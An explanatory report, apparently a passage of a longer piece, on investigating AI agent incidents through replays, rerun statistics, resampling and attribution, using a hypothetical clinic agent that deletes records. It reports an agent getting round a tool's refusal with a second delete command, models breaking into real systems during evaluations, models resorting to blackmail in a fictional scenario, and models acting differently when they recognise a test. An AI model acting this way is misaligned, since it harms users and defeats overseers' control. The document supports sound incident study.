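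Besides batch size, the way a server processes a prompt can vary. It may split a long prompt into pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. In its normal mode, changing the size of the pieces left the scores identical in 49 of 90 comparisons, and reusing stored calculations did so in three of 14. Reuse could affect the clinic's agent, because every session begins with the same system prompt and a server would probably store the calculations for it. An investigator would have to know what the server had stored that morning, and few logs are likely to include that.

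A kernel normally gives exactly the same result when rerun under identical conditions, but there are exceptions. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on one type of Nvidia chip, an immediate rerun matched exactly at only 30% of positions. The researchers traced the problem to one software library for attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. Switching off the library made reruns identical, but using the standard "deterministic" setting had not.

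### Chips, compilers and experts

A replay may also run on a different machine from the original. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 under 12 set-ups, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Two models that didn't write out their reasoning first had standard deviations below two points on the same test. These figures combine the effects of all three factors, so they don't show how much the type of GPU alone contributed. In 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds far more finely, the variation in accuracy on this test almost disappeared.

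Compilers, which translate a program into instructions for a particular chip, can have a similar effect. A new version may group the same additions differently, or it may contain an error, as in one of the 2025 bugs that affected Claude. A developer that serves a model from several kinds of hardware therefore has to find out which kind handled the request and what software it was running.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which have another possible source of variation. Each expert layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest for it. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference could send the token to an expert with different weights, which would make the difference larger. It is unclear how often this happens. In Xin and colleagues' test, the model whose text changed on 790 problems was a mixture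 of experts and the model whose text changed on 484 was not, but the two differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to routing.

### Changes behind the same name

The system may also have changed since the incident while keeping its name. Developers offer fixed versions of their models, and there is some evidence that the files stay the same. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a comment quoted by Willison, that every server loaded the same model file as at launch. But some names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's chat-latest switched to a new model on 24 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Changelog* says that the model will change regularly. After the switch, a deployer using chat-latest could not replay an earlier incident by sending the same request to that name.

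Scaffolds change too, sometimes through a default that nobody at the deployer chose. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it automatically raised the effort level in Claude Code, its coding agent, for users who had never set one, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Effort affects how much the model reasons before it acts. One session can also involve two models, because deployers can set requests refused by Opus 5's safety filters to rerun on another model, such as Opus 4.8. An investigator should therefore identify which model produced each response.

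### How one token changes a long run

A different token may only change the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent's run it can lead to a different tool call, and later steps can then differ even more.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran a model twice at temperature 0 on a task that involved adding a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs, but the 94th differed. In one run, the model planned to "search for the Paginator class", then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it planned to "check the Django source code", then searched the whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

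Runs often separate even earlier. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, so removing the random sampling only delayed the split. With a second scaffold and random sampling, this model solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. The agent therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on more than a third of the tasks. Some of this variation may come from the tools, whose results and timing can also differ between runs.

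Medical agents can vary in the same way. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) compared repeated runs, on identical inputs, of agents that place clinical orders. With a Llama model and random sampling, the clinical content differed between runs in 28 of the 43 groups of runs that included orders. The medication differed in five groups and the dose in three. The clinical content never differed in the study's other three conditions. When the orders varied but the verdict on the task stayed the same, the agent had nearly always failed all five runs, in different ways. A replay at the clinic might likewise go wrong without deleting the same records.

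Some agents vary less. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models each answered 20 questions five times at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Even a steady model has more chances to diverge on a longer task.

### Making outputs repeat, and the cost

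A server can avoid most of these differences by adding up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else it is processing. Engineers call a kernel that does this batch-invariant. In attention, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer, larger groups when it is busy. Thinking Machines Lab's version fixes the group size instead. If that size is 256, those tokens always form three groups of 256 and one of 232. With the lab's batch-invariant kernels switched on, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

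The new kernels are slower because the server can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement. The slowdown can also affect users who don't need repeatable answers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that required determinism to a batch cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* instead proposes generating tokens the fast way, checking them with a fixed method and redoing any that fail.

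The slowdown from deterministic serving has shrunk quickly. Xin and colleagues found in November 2026 that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance the few values through which the batch would affect which kernel is used. Its speed depends on tuning for the expected traffic. One model took about four times as long with settings for the wrong kind of traffic as with the right ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also built batch-invariant kernels into its training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a minimal loss of speed and lists debugging among the benefits.

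Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee that the whole system is deterministic. Qin and colleagues set a stricter standard for deterministic serving. With the model and configuration fixed, the same prompt and starting sampler state must always produce exactly the same scores, however the server schedules, splits or stores the work. On one small model, Gemma3-4B, every deterministic configuration of vLLM and SGLang that they tried failed this standard in some comparisons. Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than vLLM and SGLang in their normal modes.

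A deterministic mode helps an incident investigation only if it was on when the incident happened. If the clinic's request ran in normal mode, switching modes afterwards would give the engineer the same output on every replay, but that output might not be the one that deleted the records. If the deterministic mode had been on, the developer could rerun the request and check whether a disputed transcript matched bit for bit. This check requires the same model, serving software, chips and settings.

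### Why a seed is not enough

The major hosted services don't promise this kind of determinism in their documentation. Some let customers set a seed, a number that fixes the sampler's sequence of random draws. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the result as a "best effort". OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says responses also carry a fingerprint of the serving configuration, which may change a few times a year, and that outputs can occasionally differ even when the seed and fingerprint both match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* calls such variation "not uncommon" on Azure. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has marked the setting as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. Anthropic has warned that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature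 0.

Cohere's *predictable outputs* goes further than the others in telling customers that the same seed will return the same tokens. But it adds that "under-the-hood updates to the model may invalidate the seed", and such an update could easily happen between an incident and its investigation.

A seed fixes the sampler's random draws but not the probabilities the model computes. Suppose the draw at the clinic was 0.730, and the sampler chooses the delete command whenever the draw is below that command's probability. If the model computes a probability of 0.731, the agent deletes the records. If a busier server rounds differently and the probability is 0.729, the agent asks a question instead, even with the same seed. A deterministic mode may not make seeded outputs repeatable either. Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which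 another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

### What determinism would not fix

With perfect determinism, a developer could reproduce an output by running the exact same input again. The output could still be wrong, because a server with a bug in its arithmetic could repeat the same error every time. Reproducing one output also wouldn't give the developer the failure rate (the share of runs under stated conditions in which the unwanted behaviour appears) across the many slightly different requests that real users send.

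Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the output more than the server's own variation does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small, older models at temperature 0. About 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct when the prompt was repeated exactly, compared with 57% when it was altered slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. A deterministic server would remove the variation between exact repeats but not the differences caused by wording.

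If the clinic's agent were fully deterministic, it would delete the 1,900 records every time the developer replayed the receptionist's request. Replaying it a thousand times rather than once would give the developer no more information about what happens at another clinic, where someone types "Clean up the duplicates" instead.

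## What reruns can and cannot prove

Suppose an engineer restores the clinic's session, connects the delete tool to a copy of the database and sends the recorded input to the model 100 times. In all 100 runs, the agent asks which records to remove. This result doesn't prove that the model was not at fault or that the problem has gone away, because an agent that deletes the records in 1% of runs has more than a one-in-three chance of deleting nothing in 100 runs.

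### How many runs it takes to see a failure

If the failure rate is *p*, each run has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean. The probability that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for a 1% rate and 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the engineer has to bring that probability down to 5%, which takes

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

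runs. This comes to 299 runs for a failure rate of 1%, and about 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Real models have failures this rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times at temperature 1.

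The formula only works if the runs are independent, and replays on a fully deterministic server are not. Random sampling doesn't always solve this, because runs that share a starting point tend to resemble each other. Anthropic questioned a model at various points in an incident transcript and noted that more answers from the same points would barely improve precision.

A failure rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. The situation in which the model is tested matters at least as much as the wording. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. The company later simulated tasks that a model could complete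 only by going outside their stated limits. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the real incidents, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs. The program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour, so neither figure is the model's failure rate under all conditions.

### An upper bound after no failures

After *n* clean runs, the engineer can still put a ceiling on the failure rate. The usual choice is the rate at which *n* clean runs would happen only 5% of the time, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

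*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes n independent reruns without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be just over 0.1%. By the same rule, a developer would need 300,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.999% reliability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of runs needed for tight bounds at this level prohibitive.

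One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of anything from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Stopping at the first failure and dividing one by the number of runs so far overestimates the rate on average. If the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, because an early failure produces a very high estimate.

### Why confirming a fix takes longer than applying one

The deployer can restore the deleted line in the system prompt in a minute or so. Showing that this reduced the failure rate means comparing the old and new versions, each with its own random variation. If their failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs each version needs is approximately

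*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are the same. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 runs per version, or 4,600 in all.

| Failure rate before the fix | Chance that 100 runs are all clean | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure | Runs per version to show that a fix halved the rate |
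|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 29 | 430 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 30,000 | 470,000 |

A fix that removes the failure is much easier to confirm. If the developer knows that the old rate was 2%, then 149 clean runs are enough to show that the new rate is lower. But developers often don't know the old rate. If the engineer saw one failure in 100 runs before the fix and none in 100 afterwards, the fix may have done nothing, because at an unchanged rate a single failure is as likely to occur in the first 100 runs as in the second.

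Large differences between models show up in relatively few runs. In Anthropic's simulated tasks, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. 150 runs are enough to show that both newer models did better than Mythos 5, but distinguishing 31% from 33% would take about 8,500 runs of each model.

### Restarting from the middle of a transcript

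Rerunning a whole session is an inefficient way to study a failure that happens only after something else has gone wrong. At the clinic, the agent used a second delete command after the tool had refused the first. If one run in 50 reached such a refusal, and the agent then worked around it half the time, the workaround would appear in 1% of runs. An engineer would need 299 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the engineer instead started each run from the transcript just after the refusal, five runs would be enough.

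Resampling means restarting a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, with or without edits, to see how often it acts the same way. It measures the failure rate among sessions that reach that point. To get the overall rate, the developer has to multiply that rate by the share of sessions that get there. At the clinic, finding that share means counting refusals in the deployer's tool logs. A method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same multiplication, splitting one rare event into a series of more likely steps.

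Resampling can also show whether the original outcome was typical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5% of restarts from that point, so the original transcript alone would have made the model look more cautious than it was.

The method works on a model's written reasoning too. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. The researchers collected 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four models and restarted the model 100 times at each sentence of its reasoning. Removing the idea of self-preservation hardly changed the outcome, although a reader could easily have taken the sentences about it for the motive. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. The models often restated a deleted idea a few sentences later,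 so the researchers had to keep resampling until it stayed out.

They also found that the source of an edit matters. When they inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the models mostly carried on as before. Letting the model generate many continuations and picking one with the intended meaning had a much larger effect, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely. If an engineer typed "I should check with a manager first" into the clinic agent's reasoning and the agent deleted the records anyway, that would be weak evidence about what it would have done had it generated the sentence itself.

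### When the rebuilt setting changes the behaviour

Replays and restarts both need a substitute for the systems the agent was using. For restarts that ran over several steps, Anthropic had another Claude model write the tools' replies. Anthropic warns that these replies can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and that a restarted model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains its earlier misbehaviour.

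A more awkward problem is that the model may act differently because the setting looks artificial. In Anthropic's simulated tasks, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. Since they were right, the company is cautious about applying the results to real systems. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may behave better when they recognise an evaluation. At the clinic, a database full of patients called "Test Patient" could make the agent more willing to delete records, while a prompt that resembled a safety test could make it more likely to ask first.

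The engineer can partly check for this by comparing the rebuilt setting with ordinary sessions. If the agent asked for confirmation in 30% of similar sessions in the deployer's logs but does so in 90% of the replays, the replays are probably a poor guide to the incident.

Outside investigators have less access than the developer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and to see the complete transcripts or environments, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Without that access, investigators could not do most of the tests described here.

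### From runs to days

A session like the clinic's may last five minutes, but agents can work for much longer. The runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. 299 such sessions would take 4 to 14 months if run one after another. But the runs don't depend on each other, so a developer with enough computing power can do many at once. The times below assume 100 at a time.

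| Aim | Total runs | Five-minute session | 10-hour session | 34-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a 1% failure | 299 | 15 minutes | 30 hours | 4 days |
| Show that a fix cut the rate from 2% to 1% | 4,600 | 4 hours | 20 days | 67 days |
| 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | 30,000 | 25 hours | 125 days | 425 days |

If sessions are short, a developer can usually finish enough runs in time for a 72-hour report. If they are long, it may be able to reproduce a fairly common failure within 72 hours, but confirming a modest improvement could take more than 15 days. It could shorten these times by running thousands of sessions at once, if it can make thousands of working copies of the environment.

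More computing power can't shorten a single run by much, because each action depends on the result of the one before. It also can't help when an engineer needs the results of one batch to design the next. If each run takes 34 hours, an engineer with 72 hours can run two batches in a row and change the test once. Some conditions also take time to arise. In one of the incidents, the model's trouble began when its target machine shut down automatically at its 24-hour limit. A rerun with the original settings might need most of a day to reach that point. Resampling from just after the shutdown would avoid the wait, if the transcript contained enough to rebuild the environment's state.

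The developer also has to decide which runs count as failures. At the clinic, a script can count the missing records. For less clear-cut behaviour, Anthropic used models as graders because it had too many outputs to check by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, since a grader's errors will often affect both conditions similarly. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless run in 100, a measured failure rate of 1% may come entirely from grading errors.

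### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Researchers have tried to estimate rare failure rates without tens of thousands of runs by measuring how close each request comes to causing a failure, then extrapolating. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of requests and find the probability that each one produces the unwanted behaviour. They turn each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores to predict the highest scores in a larger set.

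Suppose the developer tests 1,000 requests to tidy up patient records. The most dangerous 1% each have at least a 1% chance of triggering an unapproved deletion, and the single worst has a 5% chance. Between those two points, −ln *p*, where *p* is the chance of a deletion, falls by about a third, from 4.6 to 3.0. The method assumes it falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have about a 14% chance of causing a deletion, and the worst of 100,000 about 28%.

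Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but not to confirm that a fix has halved the rate. They assumed that later requests came from the same source as the tested ones, and they never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

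Real users can easily break the first assumption. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show that this can happen when the test set lacks a rare kind of request that occurs in deployment, or when the highest scores don't follow a straight line. If none of the 1,000 test requests came from a clinic where a father and son share a name, the forecast could miss the requests that cause deletions. This is a serious weakness for incident work because developers often first learn about such requests from an incident.

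A developer that has the request that failed can use importance sampling to estimate how often it fails. The developer alters the model to make the failure common, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the change. If the altered agent deletes the records in half of its runs, and those runs are on average 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the original failure rate is about 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about that size from 500 samples. The altered model has to fail in all the ways the original does, or the estimate will miss some failures.

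Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training. They reverse and amplify the effect of the training, which makes the suppressed failure common, then measure how quickly the failure becomes rarer as they scale this back, and extrapolate to the safety-trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs and some unlabelled ones, they could estimate failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct sampling. The method needs both versions of the model and the full probabilities for every token, and it assumes that the trend stays roughly straight all the way back. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They use its internal activity to identify partial outputs that seem more likely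 to end in failure, and keep shifting effort towards them.

A developer has the access these methods require, but a deployer using a hosted model usually doesn't. The tests by Angell and Reichherzer also involved single replies or short pieces of code. In a long agent run, the correction in importance sampling multiplies the probabilities of many tokens, so a handful of runs could dominate the estimate. For a failure that takes 30 hours to appear, it seems unlikely that a developer could rely on any of these methods within the first 72 hours.

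### What to write when the failure does not reappear

After 300 clean runs at the clinic, the developer could reasonably write: "We sent the recorded input to the same model version 300 times, using a database restored from the 22 February backup. The agent deleted no records. Under these conditions, the failure rate is probably below 1%." The developer should also list any known differences from the original session, such as the week of missing data, and state that the load on the server that morning is unknown.

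If the agent deletes no records in 300 reruns, the developer still can't say that it didn't delete them in the incident, because the tool log shows that it did. The developer also can't rule out the model as a cause or say that the deletion won't happen again. An agent that deletes records in five of every 1,000 similar sessions would get through 300 reruns without a deletion about 22% of the time.

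Clean runs make it more likely that the replay is missing something, such as a note in the agent's memory. Suppose the engineer initially thinks it equally likely that the agent fails in 1% of replays and that it never fails because the replay is missing something. After 100 clean runs, the probability that something is missing rises to 73%, and after 300 it reaches 95%. That is a good reason to go back to the logs, but these probabilities depend on the engineer's initial guess and on there being only two possibilities, so they don't belong in a report as findings.

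If the agent had deleted records in three of the 300 runs, the developer could report that the failure recurs under the stated conditions, at a rate between 0.2% and 3%. The developer still couldn't say whether the model, the shortened system prompt or the search tool caused the failure, because all three were present in every run.

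## Finding which part of the system caused the failure

Suppose the developer replays the clinic's session 300 times, and in 27 of those runs (9%) the agent deletes records it should have kept. Attribution means determining how much the weights, system prompt, scaffold, tools, serving infrastructure and user each contributed to the failure. The most direct method is to change one of these, hold the rest fixed and compare the failure rates.

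### Swapping one component

An engineer might put back the line that asked for confirmation before large deletions and run the session another 300 times. If the failure rate falls to 1%, the missing line contributed to the failure. If it stays near 9%, the engineer takes the line out again and swaps another component, such as the search tool. Engineers call this method ablation when each test removes or reverts a single component.

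Reading transcripts can't replace the experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished transcript can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The shortened prompt appears in all 27 failed runs, but also in the 273 that went well.

They recommend resampling from an edited transcript instead, and measuring how faithfully the investigator has restored the system. In one test, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the position in the random number stream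 that determined when a tool would fail. An engineer who only compared the copies with each other would have missed this. The test used a fixed program in place of the model, so it doesn't show how much such an error would change a model's behaviour.

Swapping one component to find the cause can also introduce a new fault. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes tool calls in one format while its scaffold expects another, so the scaffold rejects calls that are otherwise correct. If an engineer tests last year's weights in this year's scaffold, the agent may delete nothing only because its delete commands no longer work. The new weights would then appear to have caused the original deletions, even if they hadn't.

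### When neither change is "the" cause

Now suppose the developer released a new version of the model in February, the same month the deployer shortened its prompt. An engineer tests all four combinations and finds these failure rates:

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.1% | 1% |
| New prompt | 1% | 9% |

The deployer can correctly say that its new prompt failed only 1% of the time with the old model, and the developer can say that its new weights failed only 1% of the time with the old prompt. Reverting either change lowers the failure rate from 9% to 1%, so by that measure each change is responsible for eight percentage points. Together that makes 16 points, which is more than the total failure rate of 9%.

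The answer also depends on where the engineer starts. Someone who added each change separately to the old system, as a pre-release test might, would see about three failures in 300 runs each time and could easily approve both changes. Someone who started from the failing system and reverted the prompt first would see the failure rate drop sharply, and might stop there and blame the prompt. Reverting the weights first would lead them to blame the weights instead.

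One way to divide the blame between the new prompt and the new weights is the Shapley value, which averages each change's effect over the two orders in which they could be added. Adding the prompt first raises the failure rate by 0.9 points and adding it second raises it by 8, so its share is 4.45 points. The weights get the same share. This split is an accounting convention, and it hides the most useful fact, that most of the failures needed both changes. A report would do better to give the failure rates for all four combinations of old and new prompt and weights.

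With 300 runs per combination, the engineer could be confident that the 9% rate is higher than the others. By the formula in the previous section, the engineer would need about 1,050 runs per version to show that either change alone raised the rate from 0.1% to 1%.

### How the cost grows

Five components with two versions each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and running each combination 300 times takes 9,600 runs. With 100 runs at a time, that takes eight hours if each run lasts five minutes and 40 days if each lasts ten hours.

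Reverting one component at a time needs only six combinations and 1,800 runs, or 90 minutes for the short session and seven and a half days for the long one. The engineer can also suspect an interaction if the separate improvements add up to more than the original failure rate. But this method fails when two faults could each cause the failure alone. If the search tool labels the wrong rows as duplicates, and the agent's memory separately contains a note to delete every shared surname, repairing either one leaves the failure in place, so the engineer would wrongly rule out both.

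As a compromise, the engineer can run all 32 combinations fewer times. Fifty runs of each make 1,600, so for any one component the engineer can compare 800 runs of the old version with 800 of the new. This works well when the component affects the failure rate in most combinations. If the failure appears in only one of the 32, a 9% rate there would produce only four or five failures in the whole experiment.

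In practice, engineers use other evidence to shorten the list of possible causes before they run anything. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the delivery company Meituan does this for a customer-service agent. For each confirmed failure, an AI system collects the transcript, the tool results, the agent's instructions and any recent changes to them. Where feasible, it then replays the failure while varying the model, the instructions, and the tools or scaffold separately. Only failures that it attributes to the model become training data, and the rest go to whoever maintains the faulty part. When it can't isolate the cause, it labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown". A first report could use the same label, since a developer that has to name a single cause will sometimes have to guess.

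Another of Meituan's rules would suit an incident report less well. If the earliest fault lies in a tool, Jiang and colleagues send the case for tool repair even if the model made mistakes later, because its later decisions were based on bad information. That makes sense for choosing training data, but a regulator looking into the clinic incident would probably want to know both that the search tool mislabelled 1,500 records and that the agent deleted them without asking.

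### Three changes to Claude Code

Finding the cause of a failure can be slow even when one company controls nearly every component. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Start | End | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
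| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after an hour idle |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new prompt |

Some users could have been affected by the first two problems at once between 26 March and 7 April. Between 10 and 16 April, someone with an up-to-date copy would have been affected by none of them. Together, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first, it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

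Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium in the first change, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to freeze. The company's tests suggested that medium effort would reduce quality only slightly, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default, and it reversed the change after 34 days. The company knew it had made the change, so the delay came mostly from judging how much it mattered.

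The second change was supposed to save users money. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would delete the model's old reasoning once before resuming. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so the model no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

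Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One concerned message queues on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Keeping all other conditions the same during a test also preserves any that hide the failure. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

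Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions and had 11 open as he wrote. Tests that used only fresh sessions would never have triggered the bug.

The third change told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, usually, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that was a drop from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 runs per version. According to the postmortem, the instruction reduced quality in combination with other prompt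 changes, so this was also an interaction.

By contrast, Anthropic says it could confirm "immediately" that its API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. It doesn't explain how, but the API also serves many customers who don't use Claude Code, and a fault in shared servers should have affected them as well. A single comparison like this may be enough to rule out one component, but finding the cause means searching all the others. On the third day, the company could have reported that the serving infrastructure was not at fault, even if it did not yet know the cause.

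### Asking another model to find the mistake

Developers increasingly give a model transcripts of failed runs and ask it what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the standard test of this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at naming the step, and it was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest transcripts, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly zero.

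People find the task hard too. The three experts spent a combined 84 hours labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

Methods have since improved a good deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through that map. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, this found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a test built from 220 failures with complete records and working copies of the systems. Letting the judge rerun the system to check suspected causes raised its accuracy in finding the right step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

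| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods on each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text failures | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Su and colleagues, small trained model | 70.8% | 28.9% |

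The high scores on Who&When Pro warrant some caution, because its creators made the failures by inserting an error at one step of a run, whereas in real incidents agents make the errors themselves. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserted errors leave traces in the wording. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-counting program that read each step's reasoning in isolation found the inserted error 95% to 100% of the time. On another benchmark, a similar program found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of the errors agents had made on their own, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the agents' own.

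Often there is no single decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up. A method that always named the last step, without reading the transcript, scored 67% to 96% in their tests.

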